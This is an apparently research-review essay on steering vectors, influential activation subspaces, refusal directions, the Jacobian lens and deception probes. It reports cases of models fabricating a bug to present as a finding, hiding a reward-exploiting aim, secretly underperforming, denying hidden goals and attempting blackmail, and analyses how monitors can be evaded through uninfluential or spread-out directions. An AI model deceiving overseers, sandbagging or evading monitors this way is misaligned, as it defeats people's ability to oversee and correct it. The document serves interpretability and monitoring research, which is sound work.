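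The side effects were not symmetric. Changing some behaviours affected many others, while changing different ones had more isolated effects. Overlap alone can't explain this, because A overlaps with B exactly as much as B overlaps with A. The study found a second factor. Side effects were larger when a behaviour's subspace was closer to the directions that carry the final decision, such as whether to refuse or comply.

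Interference between behaviours can be one-way. Suppose refusal depends on x₁ alone, while sycophancy depends on x₁ + x₂. Changing x₁ to reduce refusal will also change sycophancy, but changing x₂ will adjust sycophancy without affecting refusal. Developers who know which directions are shared can therefore avoid some side effects, provided that the behaviour they want to change also depends on a direction the other behaviour does not.

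The subspaces in this study come from activations, not from the Jacobian. The results are good evidence that safety-related behaviours interfere when their activity overlaps. They do not show whether models with smaller influential subspaces have more interference, which would require measuring subspace size and interference in several models.

### Many vectors with the same effect

The null space of J is the set of all vectors n for which Jn = 0. If J has rank r, the null space has d − r dimensions. For any steering vector v,

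J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv,

so adding a null-space vector to v leaves its first-order effect unchanged. The fewer influential directions there are, the more vectors have the same effect.

In the example with y = 5x₃, adding (0, 0, 1), (7, 0, 1) or (−4, 9, 1) to x raises y by 5. The last two vectors point in partly opposite directions (cosine similarity −0.39). A researcher who could see only y could not tell which of the three directions the model uses.

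*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) makes this argument formally. A quantity is non-identifiable if different values would produce exactly the same observations. The paper shows that repeating the same observations can't solve the problem, because the outputs carry no information about the part of a vector in the null space.

More varied prompts can help, however. A direction stays undetectable only if it is inert on every prompt, so the remaining ambiguity depends on how many independent directions are influential across all the prompts combined. Suppose each prompt has 30 influential directions in a model of width 4,096. If all the prompts share the same 30, then 4,066 dimensions stay ambiguous however many prompts we try. If each prompt's directions are perpendicular to every other prompt's, 137 prompts are enough to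 remove the ambiguity completely. Real models probably fall somewhere in between.

Non-identifiability is convenient for someone who only wants to change a behaviour in one setting, because many vectors will work. But it also means that successful steering is weak evidence about how the model represents a concept, and that vectors with the same effect in one context can have different effects in another. If the output in a new context is y = 5x₃ + 2x₁, the vector (0, 0, 1) still raises y by 5, but (7, 0, 1) now raises it by 19.

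One solution is to choose the shortest vector that has the desired effect. This vector has no null-space component. Venkatesh and Kurapath suggest other constraints, such as requiring the vector to be sparse or to work in several environments, but leave a full comparison to future work.

Non-identifiability also arises when behaviour is reduced to one number, whatever the size of the influential subspace. Researchers often do this with a formality score or a refusal rate. To first order, a push changes that number only through its component along a single gradient, so directions perpendicular to the gradient don't affect it. At width 4,096, those directions span 4,095 dimensions, even if the model's full output responds to every direction. Two vectors that produce the same score can still have very different effects on the rest of the model's behaviour.

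### How good is the experimental evidence?

The mathematics is sound, but Venkatesh and Kurapath's experiments are much less convincing. They built steering vectors for formality, politeness and humour in Qwen 2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, then added a random perpendicular vector to each. They scored the resulting texts mainly by counting marker words, such as formal and informal expressions, and compared the scores using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. It averaged 0.08 in Qwen and 0.10 in Llama, below the usual threshold of 0.2 for a small effect.

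The added vectors were probably too short for a real test. Venkatesh and Kurapath added vectors of length 1 to steering vectors they had not rescaled, aiming to keep the total length about the same. Adding a perpendicular vector does that only if it is short relative to the steering vector. For example, if the steering vector has length 10, adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 gives a length of 10.05 and a cosine similarity of 0.995 with the original. Two vectors that similar should have nearly the same effect in any model, whether or not it has a null space.

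It is also doubtful that the vectors changed the scored behaviour at all. When Venkatesh and Kurapath steered with the random perpendicular vectors alone, they measured 96–102% of the original vectors' effect. A random direction should not make text as formal as a vector built for that purpose. More likely, these percentages compare the scores themselves, not the changes from unsteered text. The formality scores seem to have been around 0.9 out of 1, since Venkatesh and Kurapath describe differences of about 0.02 as less than 2.5%. If unsteered text already scores 0.9, two vectors that do nothing will both score 0.9 and appear equivalent. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that their scores were close to the maximum.

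The same doubt applies to their most striking example, two sentiment vectors with a cosine similarity of −0.54 and a Cohen's d of 0.19. If both vectors changed sentiment in the same way, at least 77% of each vector's squared length would have to be inert. Suppose each vector has length 1, and let a be the influential part that they share. Their inert parts each have a squared length of 1 − |a|², so the dot product of those parts is at least −(1 − |a|²), and the total dot product is at least 2|a|² − 1. If the total is −0.54, |a|² can be at most 0.23. The vectors could be that inert, but d would also be small if neither vector changed sentiment. Comparing each vector's outputs with unsteered text would distinguish the two cases.

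A separate measurement counts against the idea that most perpendicular directions are inert. When Venkatesh and Kurapath made the perpendicular vectors as long as the steering vectors, the perpendicular vectors shifted the model's scores 54–105% as much as the steering vectors did. Inert vectors would not have shifted the scores at all. The lower figure is close to what Shafran and Geva's results imply, since their difference-of-averages vectors had 90% more capacity than random vectors, which means the random vectors had about 53% as much capacity. The perpendicular vectors may have changed aspects of the text unrelated to formality, which a formality score would not measure.

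Venkatesh and Kurapath also estimated the size of the null space. They report a rank of 57 for Llama and 139 for Qwen, and null-space shares of 94% and 86%. These shares do not match the models' widths:

| Model | Rank | Width | Null share, out of the width | Null share, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57 | 4,096 | 98.6% | 94.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 139 | 2,048 | 93.2% | 86.1% |

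The published shares match a denominator of 1,000 for both models. Perhaps the calculation produced only 1,000 singular values, for example from a sample of 1,000 output scores. In that case the rank could not have exceeded 1,000, and the shares describe the sample, not the residual stream. Elsewhere, Venkatesh and Kurapath use the full widths to calculate that Llama has about 71 inert directions for each influential one. Both calculations count a direction as inert if its singular value is below a set fraction of the largest, so many of these directions probably have a small effect rather than none.

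### Eleven ways to refuse

Studies of refusal offer a better test, because the vectors clearly change behaviour. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of eleven kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. These included refusals of harmful requests, incomplete questions, tasks the model could not carry out, and questions addressed to it as if it were human. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly perpendicular.

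Steering along almost any of these directions made the models refuse almost every prompt. Joad and colleagues used 100 harmful and 100 benign test prompts, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each group. In Gemma, steering along any of the eleven directions raised the refusal rate to 92–100% on harmful prompts and 93–100% on benign ones.

Differences between the directions could hardly have shown at this strength, because refusal rates cannot exceed 100%. Joad and colleagues also tried weaker steering and describe the same trade-off between correct and unnecessary refusals, though some of the non-safety directions reached the maximum more gradually. The one clear exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which barely changed Qwen 7B's refusal rates, leaving them at 50% for harmful prompts and 47% for benign ones.

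Different refusal directions can have similar effects even without a large null space. Suppose each direction is an equal mixture of a shared direction c, which triggers refusal, and a component of its own that is perpendicular to c and to the other directions' components. Any two directions then have a cosine similarity of 0.5, in the middle of the typical range. A push along any of them moves the state along c by 71% of the push's length, so a strong enough push triggers refusal.

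Removing directions shows differences that don't appear when they are added. Joad and colleagues deleted the part of the model's state along one direction and counted how many harmful prompts the model stopped refusing. They also deleted a mixed direction, computed from prompts of all eleven kinds.

| Model | Refusals removed by deleting one direction | Refusals removed by deleting the mixed direction |
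|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0–14% | 81% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14–39% | 70% |
| Qwen 7B | 1–74% | 87% |

The common-direction model explains much of this pattern. Deleting one refusal direction removes only half of what the state contains along c. An average of all eleven has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with c, because the separate components largely cancel, so deleting it removes 92%. (Joad and colleagues also write that deleting the safety direction made safety refusals collapse, which is hard to reconcile with the 2–14% that their table gives for that direction.)

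The directions also produced different kinds of refusal. Steering along the direction for humanising questions made the models emphasise that they were not human. The direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, and the safety directions produced warnings about harm or illegality. The refusal rate doesn't capture these differences. The eleven vectors are interchangeable only for someone who wants the model to refuse and doesn't care what it says or why it refused.

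### Are larger models easier to steer?

We might look for evidence that a small influential subspace makes steering easier by comparing models of different sizes, but the published comparisons have mixed results.

The broadest evidence that larger models are easier to steer comes from a study of hundreds of concepts that Beaglehole and colleagues published in *Science* in 2026. They concluded that newer and larger models were more steerable. The effects of size and age may be hard to separate, since newer models usually also differ from older ones in their training data and methods.

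*Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025), an early version of the work, explains the method. At each layer, the researchers train a nonlinear classifier to detect a concept from the model's states. They average the outer products of the classifier's gradients and use the leading eigenvector as the steering vector. They add these vectors at every layer and token. The averaged matrix has the same form as the influence matrix, but it describes what changes the classifier's output, not the language model's, so it does not measure the influential subspace.

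The Pythia models provide weaker evidence. The number of steerable concepts rose with model size, from 5 to 9 out of 23. Even if the larger model kept all five and gained four more, only four concepts changed. If size made no difference and each change were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, all four would go in the same direction one time in eight.

The evidence on the other side begins with Llama 2. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, steered models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters towards or away from refusal on two-choice questions. They added a difference-of-averages vector at one layer at a time and recorded the largest change in the probability of the refusing answer. They summarised the results with the curve

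y = 0.081 + 2.4e^(−0.42x),

where x is the number of parameters in billions. The curve gives peak effects of 0.21 for the 7B model, 0.09 for the 13B model and 0.08 for the 70B model. Nearly all of the decline therefore comes between the two smallest models, while a further fivefold increase in size makes almost no difference. The curve also has three parameters and describes three models, so the data can't test whether its shape is right.

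In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) compared the 7B and 32B versions of OLMo 2. They steered the models towards toxicity, sycophancy, hallucination and answers that contradicted a source document, and judged responses of up to 256 tokens. The smaller model consistently gave better results across four methods of computing the steering vector, including the method of Beaglehole and colleagues. In a small test on Gemma 3 models, larger models were also harder to steer.

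Larger models may also recover from steering. Llama 3.3 70B sometimes corrects itself partway through an answer and returns to the original task, even though the steering vector is still active. A study that scored only the first few words would count such an answer as successfully steered, even if the full answer might not qualify. Counting the directions that influence the next token would not reveal this resistance, because the first-order effect on that token could be just as large as in a smaller model.

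### Why the comparisons disagree

| | Beaglehole and colleagues | Ali and colleagues | Deshpande and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers steered | All | One at a time | All, with one layer as a check |
| Tokens steered | All | All | Last token at each step |
| Strength | Set for each concept and model | Average length of the difference vectors | Ten strengths |
| Targets | Hundreds of concepts | Refusal | Four kinds of unwanted output |
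| Result | Larger is easier | Larger is harder | Larger is harder |

The method for finding the vector can't be the whole explanation, because Deshpande and colleagues used the same method as Beaglehole and colleagues and got the opposite result. Where researchers add the vector could matter more. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers and the 70B version has 80, so changing one layer affects a smaller share of the larger model's computation. Ali and colleagues similarly suggest that the extra layers after the intervention outweigh its effect. But this does not explain the OLMo result, which came mainly from steering every layer.

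Differences in steering strength may explain more. If a larger model's state vectors are longer, a steering vector of fixed length changes them proportionally less. Beaglehole and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing the strength separately for each model, while Deshpande and colleagues apparently tried the same ten strengths on both. Since they looked at results across the whole range, a difference in scale would matter most if the larger model needed a strength greater than any of the ten.

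The studies may also disagree because they steered different things. The early version of Beaglehole's work includes many harmless concepts, such as human languages, programming languages and Shakespearean English. The two studies that found larger models harder to steer used behaviours that safety training deliberately encourages or suppresses, and larger models may learn that training more thoroughly. Refusal may also involve more directions in larger models, as Wollschläger and colleagues found, so one vector would control less of it.

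The starting probability could also create a false trend. Suppose a push lowers the score of the refusing answer by 2 relative to the alternative. If the model initially gives the refusing answer a probability of 75%, the probability falls to 29%, a drop of 46 percentage points. If it starts at 99%, it falls only to 93%, a drop of 6 points. The more confident model looks nearly eight times as hard to steer, even though the push changed the scores by the same amount. The Llama 2 results fit this explanation in one respect. At all three sizes, steering away from refusal had a larger effect than steering towards it, as we would expect if the models already refused most of the time. Reporting the change in log-odds (the logarithm of p/(1 − p)) would remove this distortion, because the log-odds fall by 2 in both cases.

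The target and the starting probability therefore seem to be the most likely explanations for the split, but nobody has varied them one at a time across model sizes.

None of these comparisons shows whether dimension matters. A larger model could be harder to steer because its influence is spread over more directions or because it is more confident, and the published results fit both explanations. The four models in which Shafran and Geva measured both influential directions and steering all have between 7 and 9 billion parameters, so they can't show the effect of size.

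## Does a small influential subspace make a model easier to monitor?

A small influential subspace makes it easier to monitor everything that drives a model's output, because there are fewer directions to track. It matters much less for detecting one particular behaviour, such as lying. That only requires the model's internal states to differ detectably when the behaviour occurs, which can happen however many directions influence the output.

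### Coverage

Coverage, the share of the total influence that a monitor reads, can be calculated from the influence matrix, M. If P is the matrix that projects a state onto the span of the monitored directions, then

coverage = tr(PMP) / tr(M),

where tr is the trace, which equals the sum of a matrix's eigenvalues. In the earlier example with 1,000 dimensions, the ten strongest directions have 99 of the 108.9 units of influence and the other 990 have 9.9, so a monitor that reads the ten has a coverage of 91%. Ten random directions would cover about 1%.

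This definition leaves out how much the states vary along each direction. Suppose they have a variance of 1 along the ten strongest directions and 100 along the others. The ten then contribute 99 units of variance to the output, and the other 990 directions contribute 990 units. The monitor still covers 91% of the influence, but only 9% of the variation in the output. For ordinary use, it is therefore better to calculate coverage from the matrix that combines variance with influence.

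Coverage is also an average over prompts, so it can be high even if the monitor misses a rare behaviour completely. Suppose a model sabotages its work on one prompt in 10,000, and coverage is zero on those prompts because all the influence lies outside the monitored directions. If every prompt has the same total influence, the sabotage lowers average coverage only from 90.909% to 90.900%. Researchers who estimated M from 1,000 random prompts would have a 90% chance of seeing no sabotage. They could calculate coverage separately for each dangerous behaviour, but only if they had examples of it.

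The result also depends on how many future tokens M includes, because a next-token measure misses plans that take effect later. Suppose a monitor reads every direction that influences the next token, and their total influence is 100. Other directions, which the monitor doesn't read, have a total influence of 4 on each of the 50 tokens after that. Coverage is then 100% for the next token but 33% for all 51 tokens.

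### How the Jacobian lens works

Even full coverage would give us only a list of numbers to interpret. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic researchers published in July 2026, turns a state into a list of words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues build the lens for each layer in three steps:

1. They compute how a small change to the state at one token changes the final-layer state at that token and at every later one.
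2. They average these Jacobians over token positions and over 1,000 prompts that resemble pretraining text. The result is a single matrix, A, with one row and one column for each coordinate of the residual stream.
3. They multiply A by the unembedding matrix, U. Each row of UA is a direction for one token in the vocabulary.

To read a state h, they compute softmax(U norm(Ah)), where norm is the model's usual rescaling, and list the highest-scoring tokens. The state makes the model more likely to output these tokens, now or later, in an average context. The older logit lens, which leaves out A, works well in the last layers but is less reliable in earlier ones.

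The lens often shows intermediate steps that the model never writes. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 is given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", "spider" is among the top lens words in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the state's components along the "spider" and "ant" directions, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar swaps made the expected new answer rank first on 70% of 50 two-step questions in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and on 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

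Because the lens includes later tokens, it partly avoids the problem with next-token measures. But its output is hard to interpret in roughly the first third of the network, and in the last few layers it mostly shows the next token. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether the early layers contain little that the model could put into words or whether the lens fails to read what is there.

### A sparse set of directions

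The J-space is the set of states formed by adding together a few lens directions, usually up to 25, with non-negative weights. It is not a low-dimensional subspace, because the directions can differ at every token and the full set of lens directions spans most of the residual stream in the middle layers. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) describes the J-space as "not even a linear subspace".

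Coverage is therefore a poor measure of what someone using the lens will miss. A monitor that recorded every token's lens score would capture most of the stream, so its coverage could be close to 100%, but people look only at the highest-scoring words. The lens is readable because few words are strongly active at once, which can be true even if many directions matter overall.

The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the states, but a much larger share of the effect on some kinds of reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with 90 two-step questions, each with an unspoken intermediate answer such as "China". For each intermediate, they averaged the states over prompts that implied it and subtracted the average over all the intermediates. They then split the resulting vector into a J-space part, with about 10–15% of its variance, and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part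 for that of another intermediate changed the answer to match on 61% of questions, while swapping the remainder did so on 28%. When they swapped the remainder but held the relevant J-space components at their original values, the rate fell from 28% to 6%, so most of the remainder's effect must have passed through the J-space in later layers.

Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the global workspace theory that inspired this work, question how much the J-space holds. The theory proposes that the brain makes a small amount of information available to many processes at once. In humans, this is usually three or four items, far fewer than the 25 words active in the J-space. Dehaene and colleagues suggest that many of those words describe the same idea. A later experiment supports this. While Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them appeared in the lens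 at any point, and only one or two in any single layer. A person reading the lens may therefore have only a few ideas to follow at each token, though those ideas would change over a conversation.

Dehaene and colleagues also wanted clearer evidence of "ignition", the all-or-nothing entry of information into the workspace. In response, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude an artificial mixture of two country names. The early layers followed the proportions of the mixture, but from about 38% of the way through the network, the state switched sharply to one country or the other. Someone reading the lens in these later layers might see only that country.

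### What suppressing the J-space breaks and spares

To find out which tasks depend on the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues removed each state's components along its ten most active lens directions, over a range of layers. They kept the directions for words the model was likely to output next, to disrupt its reasoning more than its ability to produce text.

The model could still classify the sentiment of a text, judge whether a sentence was grammatical, find answers in a passage and answer multiple-choice knowledge questions. But when applied over the widest range of layers, the intervention reduced its accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero. It also made Sonnet 4.5 worse than an unmodified Haiku 4.5 at summarising, translating, decoding ciphers and writing sonnets. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its working. This helps oversight because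 a text monitor can read the written steps.

A model can also use information without reading it from the J-space. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while Claude worked with a Spanish passage, Claude said that the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

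Some information does not appear in the J-space until the model needs to report or manipulate it. Claude kept track of line length well enough to break lines in the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked Claude how long a line was, numbers appeared, and changing them changed the answer.

These exceptions seriously limit monitoring. A model trained on a harmful behaviour until it became automatic might carry it out with no sign in the lens. Gurnee and colleagues raise this possibility and do not claim that monitoring the J-space is enough.

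### The lens as a monitor

The lens has still produced useful warnings. In one test, Opus 4.5 searched the web and received fabricated results, which it ignored in its answer without explanation. The lens displayed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" while the model read the results. In another test, Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some code, so it decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The lens displayed "panic" as the model changed its plan, and "fake" before the model had written anything about deception.

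Gurnee and colleagues also tested a model that other researchers had trained to exploit biases in the reward models used for training and to hide this aim. "Reward" or "bias" appeared among its top 25 lens words at the start of its answers, even on unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the hidden aim, or in the trained model when they used the logit lens instead.

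Models with implanted aims may be unusually easy to read, because narrow training can make them represent the trained subject all the time. Case studies also can't show how often the lens would raise false alarms in normal use. The lens's vocabulary has no single entry for a concept that takes several tokens to name, and the researchers could not interpret some readouts at all. The lens is therefore more useful for suggesting what a model may be doing than for confirming it. In the external commentary, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicates some of the findings on an open-weight model.

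In a fictional scenario that gave Sonnet 4.5 a chance to blackmail an executive, the lens displayed "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed the directions for words of this kind, the share of runs in which the model wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. But removing those directions also makes the model less likely to write the words. Its behaviour could have changed because that text was missing, rather than because it no longer silently recognised the scenario as fake.

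The runs without the intervention give some evidence against this explanation. In about 52 of them, the model did not write that the scenario was a test, yet it never attempted blackmail. If leaving out that statement were enough to produce a 7% blackmail rate, the chance of no attempts in 52 independent runs would be only about 2%. However, the model may have left it out for reasons that also made blackmail less likely.

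### Probes trained on 163,016 transcripts

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) tests how well probes detect lies and sabotage. Its dataset, FIBS, contains 163,016 transcripts, labelled by whether the model makes a statement it believes to be false. Almost all the lies contradict something earlier in the transcript or a well-known fact, which makes them easy to label.

They trained four kinds of probe on each of nine models from the Qwen3.5, Nemotron-3 and Kimi families. All four read six layers:

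- The linear probe reads one direction per layer, at the last token of the answer, and averages the six scores.
- The MLP probe reads the same states but replaces each direction with a small neural network.
- The EFC probe combines the layers and uses the mean and covariance of the states over the last exchange.
- The axial probe is a small transformer that looks across both tokens and layers.

The main test used SHADE-Arena, a benchmark in which an AI agent performs an ordinary task and, in half of the runs, also pursues a hidden side task. After each step, the researchers added the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They supplied the answers "No" and "Yes" in turn, and used the difference between the probe's two scores. The probe had to rank the steps from the start of the side task onward above all other steps.

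AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful step higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. The best probe had an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the strongest text monitor that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. On BashArena, a second benchmark, the figures were 98.0% and 97.6%.

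The gap is larger when false alarms have to be rare. With thresholds that flagged 1% of harmless steps, the EFC probe caught 73% of the largest Qwen model's harmful steps, at least 25 percentage points more than a text monitor based on Kimi K3. A 1% false alarm rate could still be too high for normal use. If one step in 10,000 were harmful, a detector with these rates would flag 73 harmful steps and about 10,000 harmless ones in every million steps.

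The comparison also understates what some text monitors could do. Anthropic's safety filter blocked Claude Opus 5.5 from assessing about half of the Qwen model's harmful steps. When the researchers counted every blocked step as highly suspicious, the blocks on harmless steps alone exceeded the 1% limit.

### Accuracy by model size and probe capacity

The table shows the share of harmful SHADE-Arena steps that the best probe caught for each model, with a 1% false-positive rate.

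| Model | Width | Best probe | Harmful steps caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | 2,048 | EFC | 14.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 4,096 | EFC | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 5,120 | EFC | 74.7% |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 3,072 | Axial | 75.2% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 4,096 | EFC | 73.0% |
| Nemotron-3 Nano (30B) | 2,688 | MLP | 23.2% |
| Nemotron-3 Super (120B) | 4,096 | Axial | 38.6% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra (550B) | 8,192 | Linear | 45.6% |
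| Kimi K3 | 7,168 | EFC | 64.5% |

Probes work much better on larger models than on the smallest ones, but in the Qwen family the improvement stops at 27 billion parameters. Width does not explain the pattern, because the probe detects far more in the 397B Qwen model than in the 9B model, which has the same width. The 122B model is narrower than both and has the highest figure in the table.

These results don't show whether larger models represent lies more clearly, because each model produced its own transcripts. The smallest Qwen model started the side task in only 66 of the 206 runs that called for it, so its harmful steps may have been harder to recognise. Hollinsworth and colleagues also chose the thresholds using the same steps they tested on, which makes all the figures somewhat optimistic.

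More complex probes helped on some models. On Kimi K3, the linear probe had an AUROC of 89%, the MLP probe 94%, and the EFC and axial probes 98%. Reading more tokens and combining the layers probably mattered more than the number of parameters, since the EFC probe has only half as many parameters as the MLP probe. But on Nemotron-3 Ultra, the linear probe caught 46% of harmful steps, while the EFC and axial probes caught about 30%.

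More training data also helped. On SHADE-Arena, performance was still improving when the researchers used the full training set of about 153,000 transcripts.

### Readable without being influential

A probe can be accurate with almost no coverage. Suppose all 4,096 directions in a model are equally influential, so the influential subspace is the whole stream. Suppose also that lying shifts the state by four standard deviations along one direction. If the scores follow a bell curve, a probe on that direction has an AUROC of 99.8% but a coverage of 0.02%.

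The linear probe on Kimi K3 has an AUROC of 89%, though it probably reads only a small share of the influence in each layer. An average direction in a model of width 7,168 has 0.014% of the influence. In Shafran and Geva's tests, trained probe directions had 38% more effect than random ones, which means 1.9 times the influence, because influence scales with the square of the effect. If the Kimi probe is similar, it covers about 0.03% of the influence in each layer it reads.

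Conversely, a monitor can read the whole influential subspace for the next token, and so have 100% coverage, but fail to tell a lie from the truth. Suppose a model answers "No" to a question about hidden goals, truthfully in one case and falsely in the other, with exactly the same scores for every token. If the Jacobian is the same in both cases, the two states can differ only along directions that have no first-order effect on those scores. The monitor could not tell the two states apart, but a probe on one of those directions might.

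Hollinsworth and colleagues tested something close to this with eight models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. One was trained to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider but behave normally with free users. With business customers, the probe separated false denials of this goal from true denials of other goals with an AUROC of 99.7%. With free users, it flagged only 2% of denials of the cloud-provider goal. A text monitor could not make this distinction from the denial alone.

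However, these lies left some trace in the model's output scores. When the model was then asked whether it had answered truthfully, the relative probability of admitting or denying the lie was about as informative as the axial probe, with median AUROCs over the eight models of 91.3% and 90.8% respectively. The results show that information missing from the text can be readable inside the model, but they do not show that it lies outside the influential subspace.

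The information also has to be present when researchers apply the probe. For a model trained to underperform secretly at mathematics, the AUROC was only 63%, but it rose to 93% when the conversation already contained an example of the hidden behaviour. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that, without the example, the model may not have believed it had the goal.

A small influential subspace would be most useful for catching harms that nobody has anticipated, because probes need labelled examples, while someone who read every influential direction could in principle notice something unexpected. A small subspace could also reduce the number of examples a probe needs, as it does for steering vectors, if the model's states differ within that subspace when the behaviour being monitored occurs.

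### Several directions for deception

A probe on a single direction may miss some forms of deception. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) and *Caught in the Act* (Boxo and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that models may represent different kinds of deception differently, or along many linear directions at once.

Their own results are consistent with this but don't establish it. The cleanest comparison is between the linear and MLP probes, because both read the same layers and the same token. When the largest Qwen model processed held-out FIBS transcripts, the average AUROC per layer was 92.5% for linear probes and 95.6% for MLP probes. The MLP probes' higher score could come from combining many directions or from detecting a curved pattern within a few, so it doesn't show how many directions are involved.

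The number of directions could matter a lot for monitoring. Suppose there are ten kinds of deception, and each shifts the model's state by four standard deviations along its own perpendicular direction. A single linear probe that weights the ten directions equally would see a shift of only 1.3 standard deviations for each kind. Its AUROC would be 81%, and at a 1% false-positive rate it would catch 14% of deceptive cases. Ten separate probes, with thresholds set to keep their combined false-positive rate at 1%, would catch about 82%.

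The ten probes would work equally well whether the model had 30 influential directions or 4,000, as long as the shifts stayed the same. However, developers would need to know about all ten kinds of deception and have examples of each.

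## Does a small influential subspace make monitors harder to evade?

A small influential subspace can make a monitor harder to evade, but only if the monitor reads all the influential directions and little else. If it leaves some of them out, it can miss harmful changes. If it also reads directions that don't influence the model's behaviour, its score can change while the behaviour stays the same. A smaller influential subspace leaves more of these directions.

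### What a monitor reads and what matters

Suppose a model's output is y = 5x₂ + 5x₃, and a monitor raises an alarm when x₁ + x₃ passes a threshold.

| Coordinate | Monitor reads it | Output depends on it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₃ | Yes | Yes | Little, if the threshold is well chosen |
| x₂ | No | Yes | Missed cases |
| x₁ | Yes | No | False alarms when x₁ rises, missed cases when it falls and offsets x₃ |

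Only x₃ offers real protection, because any change in it that affects the output also affects the score. The problem with x₁ is the null-space problem from steering, applied to monitoring.

Directions like x₁ can make up most of what a probe reads. In the steering example, which has 30 influential directions out of 4,096, a random probe direction has only 0.7% of its squared length in the influential subspace. The share would be about 1.4% for trained probes like Shafran and Geva's.

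Developers could restrict a probe to the influential subspace, as Shafran and Geva did for steering. But the probe would miss any information readable only outside that subspace, such as signs of a lie that leaves the next-token scores unchanged. A fixed probe would also miss some influential directions if they changed from one context to the next.

### Weak directions and unusual size

Most directions in a real model have a little influence. In the earlier example with 1,000 dimensions, the strongest direction has an influence of 90 and the 990 weakest have 0.01 each. Because influence scales with the square of the effect, a push along a weak direction has to be about 95 times as long (√(90/0.01)) to move the scores as far as a push along the strongest. Even then, the two pushes would generally favour different tokens.

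An unusually large shift along a weak direction is a useful warning sign. If states normally vary with a standard deviation of 10 along each weak direction, a shift of length 95 along one of them equals 9.5 standard deviations, which almost never happens by chance.

The protection is weaker when a change combines many weak directions. If we spread the same push evenly over all 990, it moves the state by only 3 along each, or 0.3 standard deviations. A monitor that checks each direction separately, with a false alarm rate of 1% overall, would flag about 2% of such states. One that adds up the squared deviations over all the directions would catch about 36%. (Both figures assume independent, normally distributed variation.)

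If the standard deviation were 1 instead of 10, both monitors would catch the push almost every time. Size is therefore a poor guide in directions that vary a lot but have little influence, like the highest-variance directions in GPT-2 small.

These calculations assume that the state can change in any direction. A user controls only the input text, which may not be able to produce most possible states, but training can change the model itself.

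### Errors on a high-dimensional sphere

A monitor classifies a model's internal states, so research on adversarial examples is relevant. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels it.

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained networks to distinguish points on two concentric spheres with radii of 1 and 1.3. In 500 dimensions, one network made no mistakes on 20 million random points. Yet when they searched for errors on the inner sphere, they found them at an average distance of only 0.18 from a random point. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

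They also proved that nearby errors are unavoidable in this setting unless the error rate is extremely low. If a classifier gets a share μ of the unit sphere in n dimensions wrong, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n,

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. The typical distance to an error is then at most about 0.036 in 4,096 dimensions and 0.88 in seven. Cutting the error rate to one in a million would raise the first figure only to 0.074.

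This happens because almost all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator. A classifier's errors are as far as possible from other points when they form a cap around one pole, but in 4,096 dimensions, even a cap covering 1% of the surface reaches almost to the equator.

The result assumes that the data are spread evenly over the sphere, and it concerns only whether errors exist, not how hard they are to find. The formula also treats each coordinate as normally distributed, which is accurate only in high dimensions. In seven dimensions, this approximation implies that a given coordinate exceeds 1 for 0.4% of points, which is impossible on a unit sphere. That is a large distortion when errors make up only 1% of points. Still, an exact calculation gives a limit of about 0.86, so the approximation happens to work well here.

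This result is a reason for monitors to read fewer directions. If a model had seven influential directions, a monitor that read only those could keep its errors much further from typical states than one that read all 4,096 dimensions. This would be true even if it made more errors, since the upper limit on that distance in seven dimensions is still about 0.5 at an error rate of 10%. But because this is only an upper limit, a poorly trained monitor could have errors close to typical states in any number of dimensions.

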